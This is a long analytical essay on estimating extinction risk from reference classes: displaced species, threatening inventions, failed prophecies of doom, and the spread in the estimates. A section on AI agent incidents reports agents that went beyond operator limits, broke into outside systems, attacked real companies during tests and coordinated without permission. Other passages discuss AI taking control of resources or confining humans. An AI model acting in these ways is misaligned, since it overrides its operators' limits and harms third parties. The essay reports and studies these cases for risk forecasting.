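Dividing one by eight gives a p of 12.5%, and dividing one by 450 gives 0.2%. Both estimates treat AI as a random draw from a list of animals and ignore what else we know about it. Superhuman AI would by definition surpass the most capable species on Earth, and it could use human science and industry from the start. Its arrival would be more like that of humans than that of gorillas, so p is probably well above one in eight. Freitas-Groff himself notes that humans, the exceptional case, are also the most intelligent species, which could mean that AI is more dangerous to us than we were to other animals.

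The number eight also depends partly on how biologists classify species. They described a third species of orangutan only in 2017. In 2016, the same calculation would have divided by seven and given 7.1%, a difference unrelated to AI.

But a class that contains only humans has one member, which isn't enough to show that an outcome is predictable. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) nevertheless argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it, and that this danger is a "rapid and predictable" consequence of the trait. A species also doesn't need intelligence to cause a mass extinction. Freitas-Groff mentions that cyanobacteria may have triggered a global ice age and that burrowing worms may have killed off much of the animal life of their time. These examples suggest a class of organisms with powerful new abilities, intelligent or not,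 but that class would also have to include organisms whose new abilities did little harm.

Freitas-Groff counts only living apes, which leaves out the extinct human species that resembled us most. In an online discussion of the study, he considered using those species instead. He thought *Homo sapiens* might have wiped out the Neanderthals, one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, and that climate change probably explains most of the other extinctions. One in 18 is 5.6%, close to his great ape figure, but he left this class out because the evidence was too unclear. The denominator is also too large, since *Homo sapiens* can't have displaced species that had already died out. If we count only the human species our ancestors met, none survives, although some interbred with our ancestors and so did not disappear entirely.

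### Which animals humanity resembles

The result depends on the choice of victims as well as the choice of displacer. In the table, the figure for humans as displacer falls from 50% for megafauna species to 34% for large and medium-sized mammals and 16% for all mammals. The 16% is projected from the current status of threatened species, not counted from completed extinctions. Humans are large and breed slowly, as the megafauna did, but there are more than eight billion of us, we live on every continent, and unlike mammoths we can discuss the danger and organise against it.

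The losses also depended on how suddenly humans arrived. By Freitas-Groff's figures, the Americas and Australia lost 62–80% of their megafauna, apparently to newly arrived humans, while Africa and Eurasia lost 11–26%. He compares this to the worry that AI might improve very fast. A forecaster who expects gradual progress, with time for people to adapt, has some reason to prefer the African and Eurasian figures.

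### The first fifty years

Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so using that record to make an estimate for AI over 50 years requires an assumption about speed. Freitas-Groff gives weight to two assumptions. The first is that AI works at the pace of a biological species. Humans caused almost no extinctions in their first 50 years, so under this assumption he sets all the human-based figures to zero. The second measures time in computations. He estimates that AI could perform as many computations in 50 years as all humans had performed by the time the megafauna died out, so he uses the full figures. For the first ten years, he uses about a quarter of the full figures.

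The resulting 50-year estimates run from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, and their weighted geometric mean, which he calculates from odds, is 0.524%. A geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes a root, so very low values reduce it much more than they reduce an arithmetic mean. Both means come from the study's summary tables. The main text gives 8.24% and 0.907% instead, and doesn't explain the difference.

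### Objections to the comparison

Humans wiped out other species largely through hunting, disease and overharvesting, and AI would have no reason to hunt us. Freitas-Groff replies that in all these cases a species expanded into an ecosystem and used it without regard for its neighbours, which AI might also do. This is a reasonable defence of the analogy, but it weakens the case for the 50% figure, which reflects what hunting and other specific pressures did to large animals. Nobody knows what proportion of species would die out from disregard in general, and rats and pigeons have thrived even though humans have shown them just as little regard.

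Carlsmith thinks it matters more that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI and how much power they give it. He adds that whether this control will be good enough is a separate question. Freitas-Groff agrees that his figures might be too high because humans design AI, but he leans slightly towards thinking them too low, because absolute intelligence should matter as well as relative intelligence, especially if AI can improve itself. Dogs and cattle are a more favourable precedent, since people bred them for thousands of years without losing control of them, though neither was ever cleverer than its breeders.

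Another objection is that intelligence often brings no control. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that elephants don't seem to have dominated beetles, and suggests that humans owe their position to culture and stored knowledge rather than to individual cognitive ability. Carlsmith likewise notes that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

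These cases support Freitas-Groff's decision to include the harmless apes. They are less reassuring about AI itself, because stored knowledge may have given humans their power, and AI developers already supply their systems with a great deal of it. Carlsmith also observes that copying AI systems and moving information between them is far easier than doing the same with brains.

Relations between countries suggest a milder outcome. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* points out that powerful countries today may control weaker ones but don't wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. Encounters between unequal human societies are a separate reference class. European diseases killed more than 90% of some Native American peoples, but weaker societies lost control much more often than they went extinct.

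### The other classes and the pooled result

Freitas-Groff combines the displaced-species figures with four other classes. The table gives his means for the chance of extinction in the first 50 years.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| AI incidents before the study | 0.072% | 0.139% |
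| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Freitas-Groff reasons that killing every human is difficult whatever the cause, so the estimates for these threats are a guide to how likely extinction is in general. But he thinks the estimates are probably too low for AI, because AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue goals.

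The product class covers cars, drugs and meat in the United States. Its estimates range from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, down to about 2 in 10 billion, which he estimates is the chance of dying from a fault that leads to a meat recall. He considers this class one of the least informative. So wide a range gives little guidance, and it is unclear what kind of product fault would correspond to an AI that kills everyone.

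For AI incidents, he fitted several curves to the deaths in a public database and extended them to 8 billion deaths. Normal curves gave a risk of zero. A power-law curve gave up to about 0.01% per year, but only when he counted people AI had helped to repress as well as those who had died. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. The geometric mean exceeds the arithmetic mean here because he replaced the zeros with small positive numbers when calculating the geometric mean.

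Freitas-Groff gives displaced species the most weight when pooling the classes, then known threats, and gives the others far less. The arithmetic mean is 3.75%, about 117 times the geometric mean of 0.032%, although both are calculated from the same evidence.

Two classes are enough to produce a gap of this size. If we give equal weight to displaced species and known threats, the arithmetic mean is about 3.3%, almost all of it from displaced species. The geometric mean is

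√(0.524% × 0.000365%) ≈ 0.014%

If the estimate for known threats were 1,000 times lower, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would be about 32 times lower. A forecaster who prefers the geometric mean must therefore be confident that the risk from asteroids and similar threats is a good guide to the risk from AI. Some critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject all such reference classes for AI.

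Freitas-Groff offers the results as a starting point for further adjustment. He concludes that single-digit or low double-digit percentage estimates of existential risk are consistent with the reference classes. Only the megafauna record, before he divides it, gives a much higher chance of extinction.

### Control of resources

Freitas-Groff also estimates the share of resources now available to people that superhuman AI would control. For the first 50 years he gives a range of 5% to 60%, with an arithmetic mean of 15.7% and a geometric mean of 25.8%. The geometric mean is probably a mistake, because the same method gives 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for the AI's whole lifetime, and the 50-year figure should lie between them. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem and is about four times his arithmetic mean for extinction.

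He gives several reasons for the difference. AI already looks able to take over much human work, and humans and their organisations have captured a large share of the world's resources. Past inventions have transformed the world several times but never ended humanity.

The displaced species do not contribute to the gap, since their arithmetic mean is 5.99% for control of resources and 6.69% for extinction. The higher overall figure comes mainly from two other classes, forecasts of automation, which average 30.5%, and states and companies, which average 20%. Freitas-Groff treats states and companies as agents more intelligent than any individual. The measures for this class include US government spending as a share of the economy (44%) and the share of people who are citizens of some state (99.9%). But governments and companies consist of people, so humans still control the resources these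 institutions hold, as Freitas-Groff recognises.

AI control of resources need not be a catastrophe either. A company could let AI run its factories and still decide what they make. Freitas-Groff therefore expects the existential risk, which includes permanent loss of human control, to lie between his figures for extinction and for AI control of resources. He suggests that a future in which AI confines humans to Earth by force or manipulation could be ten times as likely as extinction.

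### Classes proposed since 2023

More recent work has mostly added examples and methods rather than new base rates. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay, describes thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical precedents for each. Such precedents make a danger easier to believe in, but a forecaster estimating its probability would also have to count similar cases that ended well.

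*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes borrowing data from a similar activity without AI. For a warehouse robot, the forecaster would start from the record of ordinary mechanical systems and add a small probability ε of an extreme failure. The chance of an outcome worse than t is then

(1 − ε) × P(ordinary outcome > t) + ε × P(extreme outcome > t)

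When t is very large, the first term is close to zero, so the result depends almost entirely on the second. Experts would choose both ε and the shape of the extreme distribution by judgement, at least until AI systems had a record of their own. The borrowed data therefore help in estimating the risk of everyday failures but hardly help in estimating the risk of catastrophes.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would estimate how much a given disaster would cost, but not how likely it is.

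### AI agent incidents as near misses

The incident data in Freitas-Groff's study are now badly out of date. In 2026 leading developers disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents, which act through software tools with little supervision, went beyond the limits their operators had set. Some agents broke into outside organisations' systems. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel treated the largest case as an early warning of loss of human control. Forecasters could try to use these events as others have used nuclear false alarms, but nobody appears to have published a probability of catastrophe based on the AI incidents.

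Counts of AI agent incidents vary widely by source. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records, 336 of which involve a generative AI system that itself took the action. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that puts the total far higher than either list.

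As with nuclear near misses, the count alone settles very little, because a longer list lowers the estimated danger of each incident but raises the number to expect. If k past incidents led to no catastrophe and the future brings k more, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one catastrophe among them at

k/(2k+1)

which is about 50% whether k is 44 or 336. That figure comes almost entirely from the prior.

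To do better, someone must judge how close each incident came to catastrophe. METR's catalogue scores incidents for overreach and deception. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of them at Level 2 on the think tank's own scale of loss-of-control risk. These scores help rank incidents, but they don't measure the probability that an incident would have ended in disaster.

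Fitting a curve to the severity of incidents has the same weakness as in Freitas-Groff's study. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analyses roughly 75 self-driving vehicle incidents, of which 96% were negligible or minor. That leaves about three incidents worse than minor for estimating how often severe ones occur.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test sessions and found three in which its models had attacked real companies by mistake. Live in the Future's *The First Empirical Containment Failure Rate Is 1 in 47,002* (2026) divides the three incidents by the number of sessions and warns of what such a rate would mean given how widely people use AI. With only three events, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. The sessions tested agents on offensive hacking, so the rate may be very different for ordinary work.

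Bouke gives a reason to expect large differences of this kind. The chance that an agent exceeds its limits on a given attempt is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that it tries something outside its limits and b is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Both depend on the situation. In 20 of the 22 incident reports that Bouke examined, the environment allowed the forbidden action to take effect, so better barriers might have stopped many of them. Developers' figures also imply that agents coordinated with one another without permission about 47 times as often on tasks that were never solved as on tasks that were. A forecaster who takes a rate from one mix of tasks and applies it to another could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

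Bouke also examined 102 published safety evaluations of AI agents and found that none reported all the information needed to estimate these chances properly. Records of blocked attempts would be especially useful because they would show how often barriers work, much as counts of nuclear alarms at each stage do. Forecasters would still have to guess how often an agent that escapes its limits causes a global catastrophe.

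## Failed prophecies of doom

A forecaster can count warnings of disaster, rather than disasters themselves, and ask how often they came true. People have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years. They have also predicted ruin from many new things, some of which now seem harmless. If warnings about AI or engineered diseases belong in this class, they look unlikely to be right.

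In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) imagines a man who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man warns that we will all die or worse if we are not ready, but will have heaven on Earth if we are. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety research have the same form. He gives such claims almost no weight because humanity has heard many of them and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of experts who already belong to the worried community would not change his mind much, because trusting such people would have misled him in the past. An essay from the Social Science Research Council similarly likens stories about AI to Jewish and Christian texts on the end times, in which upheaval comes before a new Eden.

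The argument is strongest for someone who can't judge the technical case. Clever people can make false conclusions sound convincing, so the record of similar warnings may be a better guide than how convincing a new one sounds.

People who replied to Briggs objected to his choice of reference class. A physicist who warned of atomic weapons in 1942 would have been right, as would a doctor who warned in January 2020 that a new disease could kill millions. An Aztec official who ignored reports of strange ships in 1519, because the priests' warnings had always been wrong before, would have dismissed a threat that soon destroyed the empire. Briggs answered that he meant a narrower kind of claim, in which a godlike being is coming and our preparations determine whether we get paradise or destruction. That definition excludes the successful warnings, but it leaves a class made up mostly of religious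 prophecies.

### Unreliable prophets or a robust world

Failed prophecies of doom might be evidence that people who predict doom are unreliable, or that the world is robust. These conclusions affect a forecast differently.

If the prophets are unreliable, their warnings are not evidence for or against a catastrophe, and a forecaster should return to whatever probability seemed right without them. So even if Briggs is right, his argument is only a reason to disregard warnings about AI. It does not lower Freitas-Groff's estimates, which came from threatening inventions and displaced species, not from prophecies.

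If the world is robust, the estimated probability of catastrophe should fall. The evidence for robustness is the absence of disasters, and a year without one counts the same whether or not anyone predicted a catastrophe. A thousand predictions of catastrophe in 1999 would have provided only one test of the world's robustness. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon University release about research by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, reports that 48 forecasts of climate apocalypse had passed their dates by the end of 2020. Those failures all concern one planet over the same 50 years, so a forecaster who has already counted those years of survival as evidence should not count them again as 48 failures.

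A failed prophecy of catastrophe is better evidence about the world if the expected cause occurred but the catastrophe didn't. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, despite any crash programmes governments began. The world's population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia during the 1970s killed millions, not hundreds of millions. Ehrlich's failure is therefore some evidence that food production can keep up with a growing population. A preacher's failed date for the Second Coming gives us no similar evidence about any physical danger.

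### How much a failure should lower trust

Failed prophecies lower trust in a new one mainly when the prophets share a method. Suppose that every method of prophecy is either discerning or indiscriminate. After a warning from a discerning method, the disaster follows half the time. After a warning from an indiscriminate one, it follows 1 time in 100, which is how often such disasters happen anyway. If D is the chance that the new prophet's method is discerning, the chance that the new warning is right is

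0.5 × D + 0.01 × (1 − D)

We don't know what share of methods is discerning, so we start by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. D then starts at 50%, and an untested prophet has about a 26% chance of being right. A failure has probability 0.5 under a discerning method and 0.99 under an indiscriminate one, so each failure by the new prophet's own method roughly halves the odds that the method is discerning (multiplying them by 0.5/0.99). Failures by other methods are only evidence that discerning methods are rarer than we thought.

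| Failed prophecies so far | All by the new prophet's method | All by one other method | Each by a different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 17% | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 18% | 14% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 17% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 17% | 2.9% |

In this example, 50 failures of the new prophet's own method reduce the chance that the new prophecy comes true to 1%, the rate at which such disasters happen anyway, and further failures cannot reduce it more. If all 50 failures came from one other method, the chance falls only to 17%, because they show just that the other method is bad.

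Rode says that Ehrlich has predicted environmental collapse since 1970 and has called it a "near certainty", and that Charles, then Prince of Wales, set a new date for collapse when an old one passed.

Briggs's comparison is harder to assign to a column. One reply to him argued that Christianity is by far the largest source of stories about a coming messiah. If so, thousands of failed prophecies may come from a few related methods and should reduce trust in an AI researcher much less than their number suggests. Another reply defended the AI safety community on the grounds that its members discuss their arguments openly and invite criticism. This is relevant, but members of most movements believe they reason better than outsiders.

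Warnings on different subjects can share the same faults. The forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected predicted an apocalypse an average of 22 years ahead if made before 2000, and 21 years ahead if made later. About 43% mentioned no uncertainty about the date. A new warning with the same faults deserves less trust, whatever its subject.

The most relevant failures would be those of AI safety advocates, whom critics accuse of raising false alarms about earlier AI models. But these critics seldom cite a failed prediction of catastrophe by a specific date. They more often cite calls for a pause or regulation, which someone could support even if they thought disaster was unlikely. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so the forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043.

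### Prophecies that no survivor could confirm

A common reply is that nobody could ever see a prophecy of extinction come true. Rode says that truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure". *Memetic Judo #1*, an online list of answers to people who dismiss AI risk, likewise points out that humanity can go extinct only once. The observation selection effect applies to these prophecies as it does to asteroids.

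This reply applies only to prophecies of total extinction. Famines, wars and collapses leave survivors who can confirm that a prophet was right, so failed predictions of these events count fully as evidence. If hundreds of millions had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have known that Ehrlich had predicted it. The "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" in Prince Charles's warnings would also have had witnesses.

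Many dangers that could kill everyone would also cause smaller disasters, and more often. If Steinhardt's trend for past mass deaths continued up to extinction, events that kill at least 10% of humanity would be ten times as common as events that kill everyone. If extinction from disease were likely, survivors would usually remember a long series of lesser plagues. The reply therefore works best for dangers that kill either everyone or nobody, such as vacuum decay.

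Some people argue that failed prophecies of extinction count against such prophecies, even though nobody would be left to see one succeed. Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow applies here too, because humanity would probably not have survived if these prophecies were often right. Suppose 30 prophecies of extinction expire one after another. If each had a 10% chance of being right, humanity would survive all 30 only about 4% of the time. If each had a 0.1% chance, humanity would survive 97% of the time. Survivors would see 30 failures in both cases, but their survival is about 23 times as likely under the lower figure. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would take survival for granted and learn nothing from the failures. On Thomas's view the failures are informative, but they add nothing to the evidence from humanity's survival over those years.

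### Coffee and the choice of examples

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, has compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he still calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because they depress some teenagers.

Rulers who tried to suppress coffee mostly feared political talk. In 1511 Kha'ir Beg, an official in Mecca, pressed a group of scholars to support a ban, arguing that coffee harmed the body, intoxicated the mind and encouraged people to gather, according to Popular Science's *4 times drinking coffee was illegal*. In December 1675 King Charles II of England announced a ban on coffeehouses, which he blamed for "very evil and dangerous effects", as HumanProgress' *Pessimists Archive Podcast Ep 9* recounts. Neither man expected coffee to end the world. Fears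 about trains and electricity are also cited as failed prophecies of doom. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several deaths, but there is little sign that anyone expected either invention to destroy humanity.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out what the coffee comparison could prove. He first considered the principle that most technologies turn out fine, but people who make this argument also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. He then considered the principle that the world never ends, but the people who feared overpopulation did not predict that everyone would die, and mass deaths have happened many times.

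Perhaps a failed prophecy is cited only to show that warnings can be wrong. Alexander replied that hardly anyone denies this. Likewise, one wrong dismissal shows only that dismissals can be wrong. Alexander noticed that his own side argues similarly when it recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

Alexander's most useful suggestion was that the coffee story might remind listeners of a general pattern of needless panic. But people can also remember tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which society worried about too little. To use the pattern, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had.

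How the speaker found the example also matters. Suppose we want to know whether 10% or 90% of warnings are false. If someone draws one warning at random and it proves false, that favours the 90% figure by nine to one. But someone who goes looking for a false warning will almost certainly find one in either case, so the example is almost no evidence for either figure. The *Pessimists Archive* podcast collects stories of mistaken fears of new things, so it is a poor reference class for estimating how often warnings are false.

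*The Doomers Were Right*, a 2025 essay by algon33, draws the opposite lesson from the same examples, arguing that many mocked warnings came partly true. Coffeehouses did help revolutionaries organise, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people value memorisation less. The essay accepts that the benefits outweighed the losses, at least by modern standards, and that those who gave the warnings got many details wrong.

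Readers objected that the essay, too, picks its examples selectively. They listed failed predictions of the Rapture, in which Christ carries believers up to heaven, and said that only an unbiased set of cases could settle the matter. Another objection was that the essay is about warnings of social decline, whereas AI researchers warn of extinction. Both objections are fair, and the second applies equally to LeCun's coffee example.

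### Warnings from scientists

A forecaster who sets aside preachers and kings still has to decide which scientific warnings count. Sources disagree, for example, about how to classify climate change. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an online essay, groups predictions of AI apocalypse with Christian ones but leaves climate change out, and concludes that climate scientists deserve more trust than AI researchers. *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), a working paper by Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, puts climate change in a class of false environmental alarms. A passage by Will Petillo in *Memetic Judo #1* treats climate change as a warning that was probably right and puts AI in the same class.

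Petillo considers only predictions of doom that a large share of the relevant experts took seriously. He lists four from memory: overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. He calls the first false and the other three real dangers that people have so far averted or reduced. This is better than counting every prophet equally, but four remembered cases are a weak sample. He also concludes that all three real dangers threatened human existence, which is doubtful.

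Expert status alone doesn't make a prophecy reliable. Global Policy's *What is the Harm in Forecasting Catastrophe due to Man-Made Global Warming?* quotes the microbiologist Frank Fenner, who said in 2010 that humans would become extinct and that "Whatever we do now is too late". Fenner's expertise in viruses gave him no record of forecasting extinctions. The quotation includes no date, so nobody can yet count it as a failure.

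A better test of specialists came in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one died. Every new strain that officials knew of had caused a major epidemic, so they expected another. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million people received the vaccine before it became clear that the epidemic was not coming. The experts had taken the outside view, but they had only a handful of past epidemics to go on.

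Vaccination did not prevent the epidemic feared in 1976, since the virus had never spread widely. In other cases, a predicted disaster may not happen because people act on the warning. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and few serious failures followed. Sceptics point out that countries that did less also had little trouble, but those countries often had fewer computers or used software that programmers elsewhere had already corrected. The outcome therefore doesn't show how much trouble uncorrected software would have caused.

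Ehrlich's forecast was wrong even if new high-yield crops averted the famines, as his defenders might similarly say, because he had said that no crash programme could prevent them. An unconditional prophecy like his is wrong if the disaster doesn't come, whereas a warning of what will happen unless people act is hard to test once they have acted.

### Whether anyone has made an unbiased count

Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970, and all 48 that had expired were wrong. Only 11 of the 79 dated from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 failures were made in 2000 or later and gave dates less than about 20 years ahead. A 2005 forecast of apocalypse by 2015 already counts as a failure, but one from the same year that named 2100 does not. The expired forecasts are therefore the ones with the nearest dates, and they are probably the least careful.

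The forecasts that people remember are a biased sample. Rode and Fischbeck found that 81% of scientists' forecasts mentioned uncertainty, compared with less than half of other people's, and that forecasts that didn't mention it had more search results. A list built from memory or a quick search will therefore include too many overconfident forecasts.

Green and Armstrong searched the literature and asked experts for past situations that resembled the alarm over global warming. They received 71 suggestions and kept 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of human catastrophe and called for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. In The Washington Times (2013), they gave the fears of famine in the 1960s and of global cooling in the 1970s as examples.

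In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) checked the two cases on the list that he knew. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Its score meant that the forecast had been wrong in direction, as if radon saved lives, but most experts believe that it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Gelman also doubted that such limited risks belong in the same class as global warming. One of his readers noticed that no case on the list had been scored as an accurate forecast, which suggests that the selection or the scoring was biased.

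Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases that other writers had called needless regulation. Only four, including the swine flu programme, met their definition of a false positive, which required that a government had acted and that later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the risk wasn't real. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, reports that about a third of the 88 were real risks and another third were still undecided. They excluded a feared link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, also among the 88, because no government had acted on it.

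Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that Hansen and Tickner's criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but their sample can't support this conclusion. They drew the sample from other people's lists of alleged false alarms, so it is better evidence about the quality of those lists than about warnings in general.

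The sociologist Allan Mazur made the nearest thing to an unbiased count. He took 31 public controversies over health risks from technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless made the list before the outcome of many cases was clear, so he could not have chosen all of them for being true or false. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at scientific institutions were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners, while the amount of publicity made no difference.

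The table applies Laplace's rule of succession to each count to estimate the chance that the next warning of the same kind is right.

| Class of warnings | Cases | Judged right | Chance that the next is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired forecasts of climate apocalypse | 48 | 0 | 2% |
| Environmental alarms with calls for strong action | 26 | 0 | 3.6% |
| The same, with radon as a true alarm | 26 | 1 | 7.1% |
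| Alleged cases of needless regulation | 88 | About 29 | 33% |
| Health warnings about technology, 1948–1971 | 31 | 18 | 58% |
| Petillo's expert-backed dooms | 4 | 3 | 67% |

Mazur's 58% is not a sound estimate for warnings about human extinction. His cases were health risks such as DDT and thalidomide, all prominent enough to become public controversies, and he judged which warnings were valid himself. Even for warnings of that kind, 31 cases are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 41% to 74%.

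No comparable count appears to exist for warnings of global catastrophe. Researchers could make one by collecting every warning in a fixed set of newspapers and journals from a chosen period, before checking any outcomes, and recording what people did in response. They would still find no confirmed prophecies of extinction, so a forecaster would have to assume that people who are right about plagues and famines are about as reliable when they predict extinction.

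## How far the estimates differ, and where the differences come from

The estimated chance that a warning of disaster is right ranges from 2% to 67%, depending on which warnings a forecaster counts. Most of the other reference classes produce ranges at least as wide. The table lists each range with its outcome and unit.

| Reference class | Outcome | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival so far | Extinction from natural causes (upper bound) | Century | 0.012% to 0.7% |
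| Mammal and hominin species | Extinction from natural causes | Century | 0.0002% to 0.018% |
| Clear years, by Laplace's rule | Extinction from any cause | Century | 0.05% to 55% |
| All humans who will ever live | Extinction from any cause | Century | 0.05% to 18% |
| Past mass deaths | An event that kills everyone | Century | 0.001% to 2% |
| Biological attacks | Extinction | Century | 0.005% to 0.014% |
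| Nuclear crises, false alarms and surveys | Extinction through nuclear war | Century | 0.005% to 9% |
| Laboratory accidents | A pandemic | Laboratory-year | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 1,000 |
| Threatening inventions | Extinction | Invention | 0.61% to 6.3% |
| Cosmic-ray collisions | Destruction of the Earth (upper bound) | Year of running a collider | 1 in a trillion to 1 in 10 billion |
| Displaced species | Extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI | Arrival of such AI | 0 to 67% |
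| Warnings of disaster | The warning is right | Warning | 2% to 67% |

Only the first seven rows share a unit, and even those cover different causes. The two rows on natural causes are compatible, since most of the species estimates lie below the bounds. The rows for extinction from any cause should be at least as high as the rows for a single cause, because they include that cause. Gott's 0.05% for extinction from any cause therefore conflicts with the six nuclear estimates, of the nine worked out earlier, that are higher than it. The estimates for nuclear war and for biological attacks don't conflict, and someone who accepts both should add them.

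A forecaster can convert some of the other rows. Threatening inventions give about 11% per century if they keep arriving at a steady pace. The displaced-species figures apply only if superhuman AI exists, so a forecaster who thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving should halve them. For laboratory accidents, the forecaster also needs the number of laboratories and the chance that a pandemic kills everyone. To convert the last row, the forecaster would need to know how many warnings of extinction to expect and how many disasters arrive without warning.

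### Where the spread comes from

Even after these conversions, the estimates differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. The next table lists the choices that cause these differences and shows how much each changed the estimate in one case.

| Choice | Example | Results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome counted | Nuclear war that kills 1 million or everyone, per year (2008 survey) | 0.39% or 0.011% | 35 |
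| Start of the record | Laplace's rule from 1945 or from 200,000 years ago, per century | 55% or 0.05% | 1,100 |
| Width of the class | Megafauna species lost to humans or to the average primate species | 50% or 0.11% | 450 |
| Prior | Laplace's or Haldane's rule, for the year after 81 clear ones | 1.2% or 0.015% | 83 |
| Step to extinction | Share of major nuclear wars that kill everyone | 1 in 11 or 1 in 1,000 | 91 |
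| Pooling rule | Arithmetic or geometric mean of five classes for AI | 3.75% or 0.032% | 117 |

The same experts gave both figures, so the difference in outcome isn't a disagreement. It becomes a problem when a forecaster mixes outcomes within one class. In his class of known extinction threats, Freitas-Groff uses estimates of several different outcomes as estimates of extinction. They include the chance that a biological attack kills 8 billion people and the chance that an exploding star destroys more than 30% of the ozone layer. They also include estimates by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong of an "infinite impact", which they define to include a permanent collapse of civilisation with survivors.

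The estimates depend most on when the reference class starts and how wide it is. The start matters even for natural risks, for which nobody proposes starting in 1945. The midpoints of Ord's best guesses, as Freitas-Groff lists them, fall from 0.025% per century when based on the age of *Homo sapiens* to 0.0015% when based on the age of the genus *Homo*, a factor of 17.

The prior matters much less if the choice is only between Laplace's and Jeffreys's, which give estimates that never differ by much more than a factor of two. Haldane's rule differs more because it starts with a 50% chance that extinction is impossible, and the gap widens as the record without events gets longer. After 200,000 years without extinction, Haldane's estimate for the next year would be about 200,000 times lower than Laplace's.

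More data would not settle most of these choices. Research on farming after a nuclear war could narrow the estimates of how likely such a war is to cause extinction, but counting more events would not determine whether the record should begin in 1945.

### Rules for choosing one class

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics works fairly well for natural extinction. Fossil mammals give a risk of about 0.004% per century, and the narrower class of hominins gives 0.007% to 0.011%. These estimates differ by less than a factor of three, so a forecaster who is unsure whether there are enough hominin fossils can use either class. The advice is much less useful for the nuclear age, where the narrower class covers only 81 years and contains no events, and the wider class gives a risk 1,100 times lower.

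Another rule is to choose cases in which the same cause operates. Particle colliders are the best example. The estimated risk is far lower when based on cosmic-ray collisions than when based on the short record of earlier colliders. Cosmic-ray collisions are the better class because the physics of a collision doesn't depend on whether a machine or a star accelerated the particles. For AI, people disagree about what would cause extinction, so they also disagree about which past cases share that cause.

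### Weights and averages

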